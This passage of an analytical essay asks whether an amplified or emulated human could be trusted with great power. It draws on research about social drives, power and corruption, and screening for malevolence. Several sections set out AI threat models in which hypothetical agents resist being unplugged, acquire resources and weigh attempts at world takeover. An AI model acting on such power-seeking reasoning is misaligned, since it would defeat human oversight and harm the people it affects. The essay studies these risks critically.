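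The same drive affects how people plan. Byrnes thinks that a man who saves for three months to buy a car is usually enjoying himself already, rather than just suffering for a later reward, because he is proud of his discipline and tells his friends about it. If immediate pride sustains most long plans, like getting through medical school, people will seldom take a first step that everyone they admire would despise, such as poisoning a rival candidate, however good the eventual result.

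Much of this matches everyday experience, but the brain circuit behind it, centred on a few small groups of cells in the hypothalamus, is Byrnes's hypothesis. Gächter and colleagues found that people prone to shame are more likely to wait at the light. Byrnes would predict this, but so could someone who thinks the mind has a separate system for rules. The two views differ about what would happen to a person's rules if she stopped caring what anyone thinks. They should weaken if pride supports them, but might survive if they have a separate basis.

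Approval Reward supports bad norms as well as good ones. Byrnes argues that nearly everyone in a society can come to follow a norm proudly and punish those who don't, whatever the norm is. Slave owners could be proud of their good reputation among other slave owners. A person who strongly desires approval may therefore be no safer than the people she admires.

### Whether approval would keep its hold

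Byrnes himself doubts how far these drives can be trusted. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) presents a debate between an optimist and a pessimist about a machine that has them, and most of it applies equally to an amplified person. The pessimist first points out that when Byrnes is tempted to say something untrue, he imagines someone finding out and feels ashamed. He imagines this because it could happen. A mind powerful enough to rule out discovery might stop imagining it, and nothing would then hold it back. Someone who wanted admiration above all could even alter other people's brains to make them adore her.

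The optimist replies that fear of discovery doesn't explain the behaviour very well. Byrnes dislikes the thought of being caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't mind much. Yet he happily contradicts people in public when he is sure he is right, knowing that they will think less of him. He seems to want to be honest and correct, and would feel that he had failed even if nobody knew. People can also care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, without trying to brainwash the character into liking them.

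The pessimist answers that imagination alone may sustain pride for a while, but that pride needs occasional contact with real people who can object. People who live in isolation or hold unchecked power sometimes go badly wrong. Byrnes concludes that some motives of this kind could survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if they arise in the right way.

Byrnes illustrates the right way by comparing two men who are proud of knowing about wine. One took it up because his friends admired people who did. The other loved drinking wine, came to admire people who shared his enthusiasm, and became proud to be one of them. Byrnes trusts the second route more. Someone who starts from a desire for approval can learn to seem honest before he learns to be honest, because seeming honest earns approval. Someone who hates being confused and delights in working things out may come to take pride in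 telling the truth. If Byrnes is right, anyone choosing a person to amplify should ask how her virtues began as well as whether she has them. That would be hard to find out, because people who acquired a virtue in different ways can talk about it equally well.

Another objection is that approval restrains a person only while she cares about the people who give it. A violinist may care a great deal what another violinist thinks of her playing and not at all what her cat thinks. An amplified mind might come to care almost as little what ordinary humans think. An emulation might instead seek approval from other emulations, perhaps copies of herself, who would tend to share her opinions. Approval Reward would not prevent this, since it makes people care most about the opinions of those they like and admire.

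Byrnes suggests that programmers could decide whose approval counts for a machine, for example by having software recognise particular people on video. Nobody could do that to a biological person, but it might be possible to edit an emulation this way once people understood the emulated brain well enough.

A reader's comment on Byrnes's 2025 essay suggests that people can sometimes change whose approval they imagine. The commenter reports having been "pathologically selfless" until they replaced the person they imagined judging them with a fictional character of their own choosing. Afterwards, they say, they felt proud of selfish acts, and the deaths of people they loved hardly affected them. This is a single anonymous report, and many things could have caused the change. But if an ordinary person can do this by thinking, a person who can edit her own brain could probably do it more thoroughly.

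Byrnes told another commenter that he has strong concerns about whether Approval Reward would work in an artificial mind, though he can't prove it wouldn't. His account gives a reason to think human decency is more than fear, which counts against the cynical version of premise 3. It gives less reason to think decency would last among minds that no longer need or notice other people.

### Whether intelligence makes people kinder

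If greater intelligence made people kinder, amplification would provide some protection against its own dangers. The best-known experiment that seems to support this idea is reported in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2019). Students took tests on one day and returned two days later to play games for money. In the main sessions, the researchers had sorted them into a higher-scoring and a lower-scoring group without telling them. The study had 792 participants across all its versions.

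The main game was a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players earned 48 points if both cooperated and 25 if neither did. If only one cooperated, that player earned 12 and the other earned 50. After every round, players had a 75 per cent chance of playing another with the same partner, and otherwise each moved on to a new one. Both groups began with similar rates of cooperation, but the rate rose to between 80 and 90 per cent in the higher-scoring group and stayed at about 40 per cent in the lower-scoring one.

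Kindness isn't needed to explain this, because a selfish player also earns more by cooperating. A pair can expect to play four rounds together, counting the current one. If both always cooperate, each earns 4 × 48 = 192 points. A player who betrays an unforgiving partner gets 50 points once and then 25 in each of the other three rounds, for a total of 125. The temptation to cheat is two extra points now, but cheating loses 69 points over the later rounds. Proto and colleagues found that the lower-scoring players were more likely to cheat after a round in which both had cooperated. In a game without such a temptation, the two groups did equally well.

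Their other results also suggest that the higher-scoring players had better strategies but similar motives. The two groups gave similar answers when asked afterwards whether they had cooperated because it was right or because it felt nice. When the chance of another round fell to 50 per cent, which made cooperation less rewarding and riskier, both groups cooperated little, apart from one unusual session. The higher-scoring players were, if anything, slightly quicker to punish a partner who had cheated. Agreeableness, the personality trait closest to kindness, raised cooperation at first, but the effect faded.

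The players in those sessions did not know how clever their partners were. *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when people know. According to the working paper that preceded it, a hundred people played the prisoner's dilemma, and some of them were shown their own test score and their partner's approximate score. Among players who knew that they had the higher score, the odds of opening with cooperation were more than 75 per cent lower. (If 60 per cent would otherwise have cooperated, a 75 per cent fall in the odds would leave 27 per cent.) Their lower-scoring partners more often cooperated and got nothing in return.

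The researchers suggest that the cleverer players may have hoped to exploit their partners, or may have expected them to play badly and so not trusted them. In either case, the effect faded over the session as the cleverer players learned that cheating didn't earn them more, because a cheated partner could cheat back. If the partner had been forced to keep cooperating, cheating in every round would have earned 4 × 50 = 200 points rather than 192, and a selfish player would have learned to do it every time. An amplified person would know that she was cleverer than everybody else, and might face many people who could not retaliate.

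Evidence from outside the laboratory has similar limits. Criminologists have long found that people with criminal convictions score lower on intelligence tests, on average, than people without. Cleverer people may be kinder, which could be part of the reason, but they also have better-paid legal work, see more clearly what they would lose if convicted, and may be harder to catch. Psychopathic traits, such as callousness and a lack of guilt, seem to have at most a weak relationship with intelligence. The brilliant psychopath seen in films is therefore not typical, but a highly intelligent person can still be a psychopath.

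Even a solid correlation between intelligence and kindness would be weak evidence about minds far outside the human range. Suppose kindness rose by a fifth of a standard deviation with every 15 points of IQ. Extending the line to an IQ of 1,000 would put a person 12 standard deviations above average in kindness, far beyond anyone who has ever lived, and it is unclear what such a margin would mean. The line could just as well flatten or turn down at 200, and no data exist to show which. The correlation might also come from something that usually accompanies intelligence, such as a secure childhood, which amplifying an adult would not supply. Everyone in the data also lived among people able to resist them. If intelligent people behave better partly because they see that behaving badly would hurt them, the correlation could reverse once they had nothing to fear from others.

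### How much depends on who is amplified

Psychopaths are the clearest case of people without the inner restraints. Byrnes thinks both Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward are very weak in them. They may still enjoy dominating others, which he attributes to a separate drive. He describes a former boss, in his opinion a high-functioning sociopath, who now runs research at a major American university. If the description is fair, existing institutions don't reliably keep such people away from power.

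Estimates of how common psychopathy is depend on the cutoff researchers choose, because the traits vary by degree. Strict clinical criteria commonly give about one adult in a hundred, and looser questionnaires give several times as many. Byrnes's own rough estimate is that something like 99 per cent of people want to follow and enforce norms for their own sake. This estimate covers more than psychopathy, since a person can have a conscience and still follow norms half-heartedly.

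If the true figure is one in a hundred, a person chosen at random would probably not be a psychopath, but a random group of 100 would have a 63 per cent chance of including at least one. Screening would help. Suppose an interview detects 90 per cent of psychopaths and wrongly rejects 10 per cent of everyone else. Only about one in 900 of those who passed would be a psychopath. But if the prospect of great power attracted enough psychopaths to make up a tenth of the applicants, the figure would rise to about one in 80. Psychopaths who applied would also have a strong motive to learn the right answers.

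Whoever controlled an emulation could test it more thoroughly, for instance by leaving a copy alone with an open cash register many times. Such tests would be ethically troubling, and a copy might behave well because it suspected someone was watching. They would also show only how the person behaves before amplification. Most of the people who passed would have ordinary consciences, which restrain them much more from some kinds of harm than from others.

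### Strangers, animals and future people

A mother who spends her money on her own children doesn't endanger children on another continent as long as they don't depend on her. If she controlled most of the world's resources, they would depend on her, and the same neglect could kill them.

Byrnes thinks that inborn detectors for faces, gaits, speech and touch help determine whom people sympathise with. These detectors respond reliably to family members and not at all to bacteria, while people and cultures disagree about flies and bees. Someone may start to care about bees after reading an article about them or noticing that her friends have started to care. People can also withhold sympathy when feeling it would be unpleasant, usually without noticing that they have chosen to.

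Amplification could affect both how people detect others' feelings and how tempted they are to look away from suffering. To an emulation running a million times faster than a human, a brief smile would seem to last for days. We can only guess whether a nearly motionless face would still arouse sympathy. A powerful person could also arrange her surroundings so that she never saw anyone suffer, just as most people who eat meat never see a slaughterhouse.

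A little concern for strangers protects them only if it outweighs the person's desire for what she would give up to spare them. Great wealth could make that sacrifice small. Someone who owned a million houses and cared even slightly about a homeless family would lose almost nothing by giving them one. In the dictator games, too, people who are free to keep everything often give something away. But a person with enormous plans might find a use for every house, and the treatment of animals is strong evidence that a little concern is not always enough. Many people would say that they care about chickens, yet they buy meat from farms where chickens suffer badly, because it is cheaper.

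Love for particular people therefore gives strangers limited protection. In ordinary life, rules protect them more. A father who cares far more about his daughter than about the girl next door still doesn't steal the girl's lunch, and he would probably be ashamed to. Other restraints keep his partiality safe. If he kept those restraints after amplification, he could go on loving his daughter best without harming the neighbours.

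Animals have less of this protection, because the rules that people grow up with permit a great deal of harm to them. Future people have even less. No one can see their faces and feel sympathy, and they can't thank or reproach anyone now alive, so a person who wants their approval has to imagine it. Someone who expected to live long enough to meet the people of the next century would have more reason to think about them, but those people would be far more remote from a fast emulation than from anyone alive today. An emulation running a thousand times faster than a human would live through 100,000 subjective years per century.

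## Whether power corrupts

The historian Lord Acton wrote in 1887 that "power tends to corrupt, and absolute power corrupts absolutely." This is the most common premise in arguments against trusting an amplified human. For example, Dearnaley quotes it in *3. Uploading*.

People use "power corrupts" to make three claims. One is that power makes people worse. Another is that power lets people act on faults they already had. The third is that bad people are more likely to gain power, so the powerful would be worse than average even if power didn't change them.

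Suppose a committee wants to amplify someone and picks a nurse whom everybody trusts and who never asked for the job. If power changes people, she will get worse however carefully the committee chose. If power only reveals character, hers will stay the same, but forty years of good behaviour on a ward may be poor evidence of what she would do without limits. If the only problem is that bad people seek power, the history of tyrants is weak evidence about her, and she is no more dangerous than any other trusted nurse.

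All three claims may be partly true, and they are hard to separate by studying people who already have power. *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, 2015) points out that a corrupt official may have been corrupt before he sought office. Psychologists try to avoid this problem by giving power to people at random.

### Experiments on power

Much of this research tests a theory that Dacher Keltner, Deborah Gruenfeld and Cameron Anderson published in 2003. They argued that power draws people's attention to rewards, improves their mood and loosens their self-control, while people without power watch for threats and hold back. *The approach-inhibition theory of power* (2025) combines 813 samples, totalling 269,534 participants, and finds good support for the theory. The combined results suggest that power affects behaviour mostly through how people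 feel. Psychologists had long assumed that it mainly alters how people think, according to *Why power makes people bolder* (2026), from the W. P. Carey School of Business.

Galinsky, Gruenfeld and Magee (2003), in *From power to action*, found that people who had power in a group task were more likely to take another card at blackjack, and that people whom the researchers had prompted to think about power were more likely to do something about an annoying electric fan. In a third experiment, the same kind of prompt made people more likely to act in a social dilemma, whether the action helped others or harmed them. Boldness therefore differs from selfishness, since a bold person may do more good as well as more harm, but she is also more likely to act before anyone has checked the risks.

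Bendahan and colleagues tested selfishness directly. They randomly chose 162 of 478 Swiss business students as leaders, and each leader decided once, anonymously, how to divide points worth money. A leader could leave the payments alone, give up a few points so that followers gained more, or take 50 extra points while followers lost 60 in total. Some leaders had three followers instead of one, and some could also choose to take 150 points while followers lost 180. Among leaders with one follower and without the 150-point option, an estimated 39 per cent chose selfishly. Having either three followers or the 150-point option raised this to about 60 per cent, and having both raised it to 78 per cent.

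In a second experiment, the researchers asked everyone beforehand what a responsible leader should do, and only 3 per cent favoured the selfish option. Then 168 leaders made fifteen decisions each, in three stages. All started with one follower, but 72 randomly chosen leaders gained power twice.

| Stage | What the 72 leaders gained | Chose selfishly in all five rounds: the 72 | The other 96 |
|---|---|---|---|
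| 1 | Nothing yet | 20% | 14% |
| 2 | Two more followers | 25% | 13% |
| 3 | The 150-point option | 39% | 15% |

Among leaders who had rejected the selfish option beforehand, 47 per cent of those with little power never chose it in the last two stages, compared with 19 per cent of those with more power. These percentages are estimates from a statistical model. Leaders who scored high on an honesty questionnaire were less selfish at the start, but the researchers found no sign that honesty protected them from the effect of power. That effect was more than twice as strong in leaders with high testosterone as in those with low.

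Chance decided who gained power, so power clearly caused the difference. It doesn't follow that power changed anyone's character. Bendahan and colleagues describe a leader's satisfaction with a formula, which in slightly different notation is

*U* = *L* + *lx* − *c*(*p*) · max(*x* − *n*, 0).

Here *L* is the money she starts with, *x* is how far she exploits her position, and *l* is what she gains from each unit of exploitation. The norm *n* is the most that others would accept, and *c*(*p*) is how bad she feels about each unit beyond it. They assume that *c* shrinks as her power *p* grows. Her discomfort rises in proportion to what she takes beyond the norm, so a larger prize alone would never tempt someone who had refused a smaller one. The jump in the third stage would then mean that power had weakened her conscience.

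But many people feel bad about breaking their word, however little they gain by it. Someone who would give up 100 points to avoid that feeling would refuse to break their word for 50 points but do it for 150, with no change in conscience. Having more followers also meant that a leader who chose the selfish option did less harm to each one. A lone follower lost 60 points, while three followers lost only 20 each.

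Some researchers think power lastingly changes how people see themselves. Mead et al. (2018) proposed that it corrupts by increasing narcissism, especially the sense of being entitled to exploit others. Other researchers think the effect depends on what the person was already like. DeCelles and colleagues argue this in *Does power corrupt or enable?* (2012), using a survey of working adults and a laboratory experiment. They measured moral identity, which is roughly how much being moral matters to a person's self-image. When people felt powerful, those with a weak moral identity acted more selfishly and those with a strong one acted less selfishly. Feeling powerful also seemed to make the first group less alert to moral issues and the second group more alert. *Interpersonal Power* (2013), a review of the field, likewise suggests that power frees people to express themselves, so whether the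 results are good or bad may depend on the individual.

The finding that moral identity protects against corruption by power is hard to reconcile with the finding that a high honesty score does not. The two questionnaires measure different things, and DeCelles and colleagues studied the feeling of power, whereas Bendahan and colleagues gave leaders actual control of money. For the committee and its nurse, this means that some kinds of good character may withstand power, but nobody has shown which test would identify them.

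### What survives replication and review

In many experiments on power, the participants only remember or imagine having it, and they may guess what the researchers expect. The field's best-known failure to replicate concerns power posing. In 2010 three psychologists reported that holding expansive postures for two minutes raised people's testosterone and made them more willing to gamble. Ranehill and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2015 with 200 people instead of 42. They found that the poses made people feel more powerful but changed neither their hormones nor their gambling.

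Another well-known result needs independent confirmation because one of the paper's co-authors, Diederik Stapel, later admitted to inventing data in other studies. *Power and hypocrisy* (Lammers and colleagues, 2010) reported that powerful participants condemned other people's cheating more than powerless ones did, but cheated more themselves. If the result holds, an amplified person might go on sincerely denouncing wrongdoing while doing more of it.

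Recent reviews have found mixed results. *Differentiating the effects of power and status on unethical behavior* (Zhang and Wei, 2024) found across 132 samples that power, meaning control over others, was associated with more unethical behaviour, while status, meaning respect from others, was associated with less. *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) combined 106 results from 14,871 people and found that a temporary sense of power ("state power") had no significant overall effect on helping, giving and cooperating.

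The average combines very different results for public and private behaviour. When other people could see what participants did, power made them more generous, by about three quarters of a standard deviation. In private it made them less generous, by a little over a third of a standard deviation, although the margin of error just includes no effect. This is discouraging if an amplified person could do most things unseen. However, the public figure is uncertain because it comes from ten results, and four of these appear to be two experiments that Zhu and colleagues counted twice, once from a thesis and once from an article. The group sizes and the proportions of women match exactly. The other six results all show power increasing generosity.

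There is also evidence against the view that power corrupts. *Elevated power promotes prosocial behavior more than elevated status* (2025) reports experiments with 824 people in which those in powerful roles were more likely than those in respected roles to help someone or prevent harm when doing so would damage their own reputation. Among another 150 people, those who felt more powerful gave more away anonymously. Caring less about what others think may make it easier both to cheat them and to defend someone unpopular.

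### Rulers as evidence

Acton was writing about rulers, and autocrats have done far worse things than anyone in a laboratory study. But autocrats are a biased sample of people, as Dearnaley concedes. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, explain that where law has broken down, people who are reluctant to murder and betray are at a disadvantage in gaining power. If one person in a hundred is malevolent, and such people are thirty times as likely as others to seize power, then 23 per cent of autocrats will be malevolent even if power changes nobody.

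Rulers who never competed for power are better evidence of whether it corrupts. Althaus and Baumann note that hereditary monarchy and selection by lot should produce rulers who are, on average, as malevolent as everyone else. Many kings who inherited their thrones were cruel, and competition for the crown can't explain every case. But princes who grow up among flatterers may not show how power would affect someone like a nurse.

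If power changes people, rulers should also get worse over the years. Robert Mugabe is a common example, since he took office in Zimbabwe in 1980 promising reconciliation and ended by ruining the economy. But his soldiers began massacring civilians in Matabeleland in 1983, so his opportunities may have changed more than he did. Comparing long reigns with short ones doesn't settle the question either, because ruthless rulers are better at staying in office and would have long reigns and terrible records even if power didn't change them.

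Rulers' characters still seem to matter after they gain power. The economists Jones and Olken (2005) compared economic growth before and after leaders died in office from illness or accident. Growth tended to change when an autocrat died, but not when a democratic leader did. If absolute power made everyone equally bad, it would matter less which autocrat was in charge. Gallagher and Allen (2014, cited in Althaus and Baumann) found that American presidents who scored higher on altruism were less likely to use military force. Experts also rate politicians with autocratic tendencies as more narcissistic, psychopathic and manipulative than other politicians, though experts may be unfair to those they dislike.

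Some rulers have given up power. The Roman dictator Sulla resigned after having thousands of his enemies killed. The emperor Diocletian retired to a palace on the Adriatic in 305. George Washington returned his commission as commander of the army in 1783 and later declined a third term as president. Juan Carlos I of Spain, whom Franco had chosen as his successor, used the position to help bring in democracy. Althaus and Baumann list him with Atatürk, Gorbachev, Lee Kuan Yew and Marcus Aurelius as men who rose in fairly autocratic systems and still governed comparatively well. We can't tell from a few famous examples how common such people are, and Sulla's case shows that someone who gives up power may still have used it brutally. Other rulers may have stayed in power only because it wasn't safe to leave.

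### Screening for malevolence

Althaus and Baumann accept that power tends to corrupt, but they are more concerned about malevolent people gaining it. They define malevolence as very high levels of four overlapping traits that psychologists call the Dark Tetrad: Machiavellianism (manipulating others without regard for morality), narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. These traits are fairly stable over a lifetime and partly genetic. Hitler, Mao and Stalin all seem to have had several of them.

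Althaus and Baumann acknowledge that historians may look harder for signs of malevolence in leaders who caused disasters. Extreme ideologies may also explain more of the killing than personality does, though Khrushchev and Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's ideology and did much less harm. Althaus and Baumann are only somewhat confident in the links they draw between malevolent leaders and dangers to humanity's long-term future.

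Emulation could make a malevolent ruler permanent, because a dictator who runs as software doesn't have to die. It would also offer an unusual chance to exclude such people. The first few people emulated might have enormous influence over everything that followed, so Althaus and Baumann want them screened for malevolence before the scan. They add that competition among emulations could later produce malevolence even if none of the originals had it.

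Althaus and Baumann take a similar view of genetic enhancement. They don't advocate it, and think the risks from extremely intelligent sadists and psychopaths would outweigh any plausible benefit. If parents are going to select embryos anyway, they could avoid those with the highest genetic scores for dark traits, perhaps the top 1 per cent, which would barely change the average level of these traits. Althaus and Baumann warn that a government could use the same technique to breed out rebelliousness.

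A screening test has to catch people who are trying to pass it, but most psychopaths researchers have studied committed crimes and got caught. The standard checklist for psychopathy also mixes cruelty and lack of guilt with impulsiveness, and Althaus and Baumann think the most dangerous people have the cruelty without the impulsiveness. Such people can be charming for decades and can fool experienced politicians. Churchill, for example, reportedly said that Chamberlain had been wrong to trust Hitler, but that he didn't think he himself was wrong about Stalin.

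Althaus and Baumann therefore hope for tests that a clever liar can't manipulate. Former colleagues could rate the candidate, although she may have charmed or bribed them. Brain scans might detect pleasure at seeing others in pain, but researchers would have to develop them using known psychopaths, who are mostly those who got caught. A government could also misuse a trusted test by declaring its opponents psychopaths. In comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, Clare Diane asks why there has been so little research on reducing the impact of dangerous people, and finds no compelling reason not to do it.

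A perfect test would screen out bad people who seek power, and it might find hidden faults that power would otherwise reveal. But if power changes people, the nurse could pass honestly and become corrupt ten years later. Somebody would have to keep testing her and still be able to act on the results.

### Power that depends on nobody

The stakes in the experiments were tiny. A selfish choice in Bendahan's second experiment usually gained the leader a dollar and cost the followers $1.20 between them. Larger rewards might tempt more people, but larger harms might also deter more people, since someone who would take $1.20 from a stranger may be horrified at the thought of starving him. The leaders also knew that the game would soon end and that the researchers limited what they could do. But their power was less checked than a president's in one respect, because the followers couldn't retaliate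 and nobody knew which leader had taken their money.

Real power can also make people more careful. Wei and Jiao (2025) combined 261 results in *The behavioral theory of approach-inhibition of power* and found that feeling powerful makes people less inhibited, while actually having power also has a direct effect that makes them more inhibited. One possible reason is that people with real power have more to lose and more people to answer to. An amplified person might feel powerful without having those reasons for caution.

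Rulers, unlike the students, have held power over life and death, but they have always depended on other people to exercise it. Stalin needed police, generals and officials, any of whom might have turned on him. If he had his old comrades shot mainly to protect his position, a ruler whom nobody could remove would have less reason to do the same. But if he did it because he was vindictive or enjoyed it, such a ruler would have no reason to stop. Dependence on others also limits what a ruler can do, because people can refuse orders, as soldiers sometimes do when told to fire on a crowd. A mind that ran its own factories and weapons would have less to fear from its subordinates, but they could not stop it by refusing orders.

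Ordinary people have sometimes had nearly total power over a few others without competing for it. Slave owners routinely whipped the people they owned and sold children away from their mothers. The idea that bad people seek power explains little of this, since many owners had inherited the people they owned. Parents have nearly total power over a baby, who can't resist, leave or tell anyone, and most are tender with it. Law and custom backed the owners and restrain the parents, but love probably accounts for much of the difference. Even so, few adults would want someone more powerful to treat them as a loving parent treats a baby.

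## Whether an amplified human would seek power

The students in the experiments on power received it by chance, and many slave owners inherited it, but an amplified person might have to seek it. Power-seeking means trying to gain or keep more control over resources and other people than others have granted. Suppose a librarian enjoys her work, her friends and her allotment, and has never tried to rule the world. If somebody amplified her until she could, whether she would try would depend on why she hadn't tried before.

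### Instrumental convergence

The argument that an amplified human would seek power starts from how useful power is. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, claimed that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves, keep their goals from changing and acquire resources. He called these tendencies drives and said they will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them.

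In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) imagines a robot whose only goal is to win as many chess games as possible against good players. It can't win if somebody unplugs it, so it has a reason to stop anyone who keeps trying, and its goal gives it no reason to avoid murder. Faster computers and paid tutors would improve its chess, so it also has a reason to break into other people's computers and rob banks.

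*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) states the idea more carefully as the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue such means because they are useful. Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an urge that willpower might resist. For example, most people have good reason to fill in a tax return, though hardly anyone has a drive to do so.

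Power would also help the librarian buy every book ever printed, pay for her friends' operations and keep developers off her allotment. But unlike the robot, which cares only about chess, she also cares about the people she might hurt. Omohundro compares the robot to a "paranoid human sociopath fixated on chess". He puts sociopaths at 4 per cent of the population and 20 per cent of prisoners, which would make them six times as likely as other people to be in prison. He thinks laws and policing usually keep sociopaths from causing harm, and he wants both cooperative goals and law enforcement for machines. An amplified librarian might be beyond the reach of the police, so preventing harm would depend more on her other goals.

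### What the formal results assume

Alexander Turner and colleagues stated the argument mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). In their model, a single agent moves between a finite number of states. It knows how its actions lead from one state to another, and it always follows a policy that earns the most reward. Its power in a state is roughly how much reward it could earn from there, averaged over many possible goals.

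Suppose an agent reaches a fork where the left path leads to one final state and the right path leads to a junction from which it can reach any of three others. If its favourite is equally likely to be any of the four, a far-sighted agent will go right three times out of four. Being switched off is like the left path because it leaves only one outcome, while staying on may leave thousands. More generally, Turner and colleagues prove that in environments where the larger set of options contains a match for the smaller one, the best policy keeps more options open for most ways of assigning rewards to the states.

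Using this theorem as a forecast requires treating the agent's goal as a random draw, but the librarian's goals come from her genes, her upbringing and the people she has known. The agent at the fork also cares only about where it ends up, so it can't object to what it does on the way. And because the model has no other agents, keeping options open takes nothing from anyone. A student who puts off choosing a medical specialty also keeps her options open without dominating anybody.

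The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, objects to an earlier step in the argument, on the grounds that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve his goals, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take. Power with no downsides would be useful, but so would free birthday candles, and nobody predicts that superintelligent machines will hoard those. Some reply that gaining power would have very little downside for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a downside is whatever an agent doesn't want, so this reply already assumes something about the agent's desires.

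Gallow then works out what an agent would choose if its desires were drawn at random from all possible desires, including desires about which action it takes. Between any two actions, such an agent is as likely to prefer one as the other. Among three or more, it is somewhat more likely to choose an action that leaves less to chance. Suppose two actions have certain results, a third has four equally likely results, and how much the agent likes each result is drawn independently from the same bell curve. The agent will choose the third action about 28 per cent of the time and each of the others about 36 per cent. Gallow also finds biases towards keeping one's present desires and towards having more choices later, but no general bias towards survival, resources or cognitive enhancement.

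But Gallow also proves that in a choice among three actions, the random agent has at least a 25 per cent chance of choosing any given one, even seizing the planet. His criticism weakens the claim that power-seeking is the default for every mind, but it doesn't show that an arbitrary mind would be safe. Both his calculation and Turner's are for an agent whose wants are unknown. We know quite a lot about what librarians want, so neither calculation gives the probability that the librarian would seek power.

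### When an attempt would be worth it

In *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes what else must be true before an agent with a use for power will try to take it. His example is a human employee who could hack her company's payment system and steal about $10 million, and who thinks she has an even chance of getting away with it. Her decision depends on how much she likes her present life (satisfaction), how much she wants money that she would have to spend as a fugitive (ambition), how much she minds lying and stealing (inhibition), and how much she fears getting caught (failure aversion).

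A simple model puts numbers on the librarian's choice. Let ruling the world be worth 1 to her, and let a failed attempt, which would end in prison or death, be worth 0. Her present life is worth *b*. Let *p* be her chance of success and *c* the moral cost of trying, which she pays whether she succeeds or not. An attempt is then worth *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 − *c*, so she tries only if

*p* − *c* > *b*.

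Suppose she is contented, so *b* is 0.9. If she has no scruples, *c* is 0, and trying to take over the world gives her 0.1 to gain and 0.9 to lose. She therefore tries only if her odds of success are better than nine to one, which amplification might give her. She would not try at *p* = 0.5, but she would at *p* = 0.95. If *c* is 0.15, she never tries, because even certain success would be worth only 0.85 to her, less than the 0.9 she already has.

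| Person | *b* | *c* | Tries once *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contented, no scruples | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Contented, slight scruples | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Contented, firm scruples | 0.9 | 0.15 | Never |
| Unhappy, no scruples | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Unhappy, firm scruples | 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.55 |

Contentment alone protects other people only while success is doubtful. If the librarian were happier, so that *b* was 0.99, she would simply wait for a 99 per cent chance of success. A moral cost stops her at any *p* if it is at least 1 − *b*, the amount she would gain from certain success. A contented person has little to gain, so a small moral cost is enough to stop her, though the same cost would not stop someone who was miserable.

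In practice, whether an amplified human attempts a coup depends on her estimate of *p*, her chance of success. If she puts it at 95 per cent when it is really 50, she will try, and half the time the world will have to deal with a failed coup by a very intelligent person.

Under this model, it isn't very reassuring that almost none of the world's eight billion people are trying to rule it, because for nearly all of them *p* is close to zero. Even a wretched man with no scruples, whose *b* is 0.01, wouldn't try if his chance were one in a million, so his behaviour would look the same as the librarian's.

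### Restraints that amplification would remove

Amplification would first remove the most obvious restraint, a low chance of success, unless the amplified person had rivals of similar ability. It would also remove the fear of punishment. At *p* = 0.5 the librarian has an even chance of losing everything, but at *p* = 0.99 the risk of failure reduces the value of trying by only 0.01. Amplification could also make failure less painful. If she ran as software and expected a hidden backup to survive, a failed attempt might be worth 0.5 to her instead of 0. Without scruples, she would then try once *p* exceeded 0.8.

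Seeking power can also take people away from things they value more. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, an earlier version of Carlsmith's analysis, describes someone who wants to spend the week with their family and also wants to make one paperclip. Taking over the world would let them check repeatedly that they had made the paperclip, but they would have to leave their family for a month of hacking and building. They would probably stay home and accept being slightly less sure that they had made it.

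A shortage of time would restrain an emulation much less than it restrains anyone alive now. An emulation running a thousand times faster than a human could finish a month's work in 43 minutes. She would still experience a month away from her family, as Gallow's point about costs suggests. She could have a copy do the work instead, though the copy might resent it.

Most people have never thought about how they might take over the world. Carlsmith says that before an agent becomes dangerous it must, among other things, consider such a plan and follow it through. He notes that humans often fail to follow through, as when they resolve to go to the gym every day and then don't. Someone who can review thousands of plans in a second is more likely to come across one for taking over the world. That matters little if she would reject it at once, as someone who wants a coffee would reject world domination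 as a way to get one. But a person who is harmless only because he has never thought of a profitable crime may become dangerous once he is cleverer.

### Contentment and virtual palaces

Some desires go away once people satisfy them. Someone who has had enough dinner doesn't want another. Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. It keeps acquiring resources to check that there are 32, because it loses nothing by checking and has no better option. A human librarian, by contrast, goes home after counting the returned books twice.

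Other desires have no natural end. Bostrom observes that people seek far more wealth than they need, much of it for status, friends, mates and influence. Status is relative, so making everybody richer doesn't satisfy the desire for it. The AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that if an AI has many complicated preferences, at least one is likely to be open-ended, and then the AI as a whole can never have enough. Likewise, the librarian may be easy to please about food and housing but always want to read more. Carlsmith replies, in a later essay in the same series, that an open-ended desire gives an agent some reason to take over, but inhibition and fear of failure can still outweigh it. In the model, her love of reading keeps *b* below 1, and the outcome still depends on *p* and *c*.

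If contentment matters, making people more contented might help. An emulation could have a palace, banquets and servants in software at very little cost, without taking them from anyone. In *3. Uploading*, Dearnaley argues that digital dictators would still be a problem because they would want more than this. As well as palaces, he thinks they would want financial reserves, the admiration of their near-equals, the adulation of the masses, the ability to make people behave as the dictators think they should, and comforts for their relatives, some of whom would still be living in the physical world.

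Software could supply some of these things better than others. Virtual food might be as good as the real thing to someone with a virtual body. Admiration is harder to supply, because a crowd of puppets that cheer on command might please someone who enjoys computer games, but not someone who wants the respect of people she respects. If the admirers are emulated people, their admiration could be genuine, but then the dictator rules real people, who may be suffering. Obedience raises the same difficulty. Security can't be purely virtual, because somebody could unplug the machine that runs the virtual world, and the dictator may want control over anyone who might.

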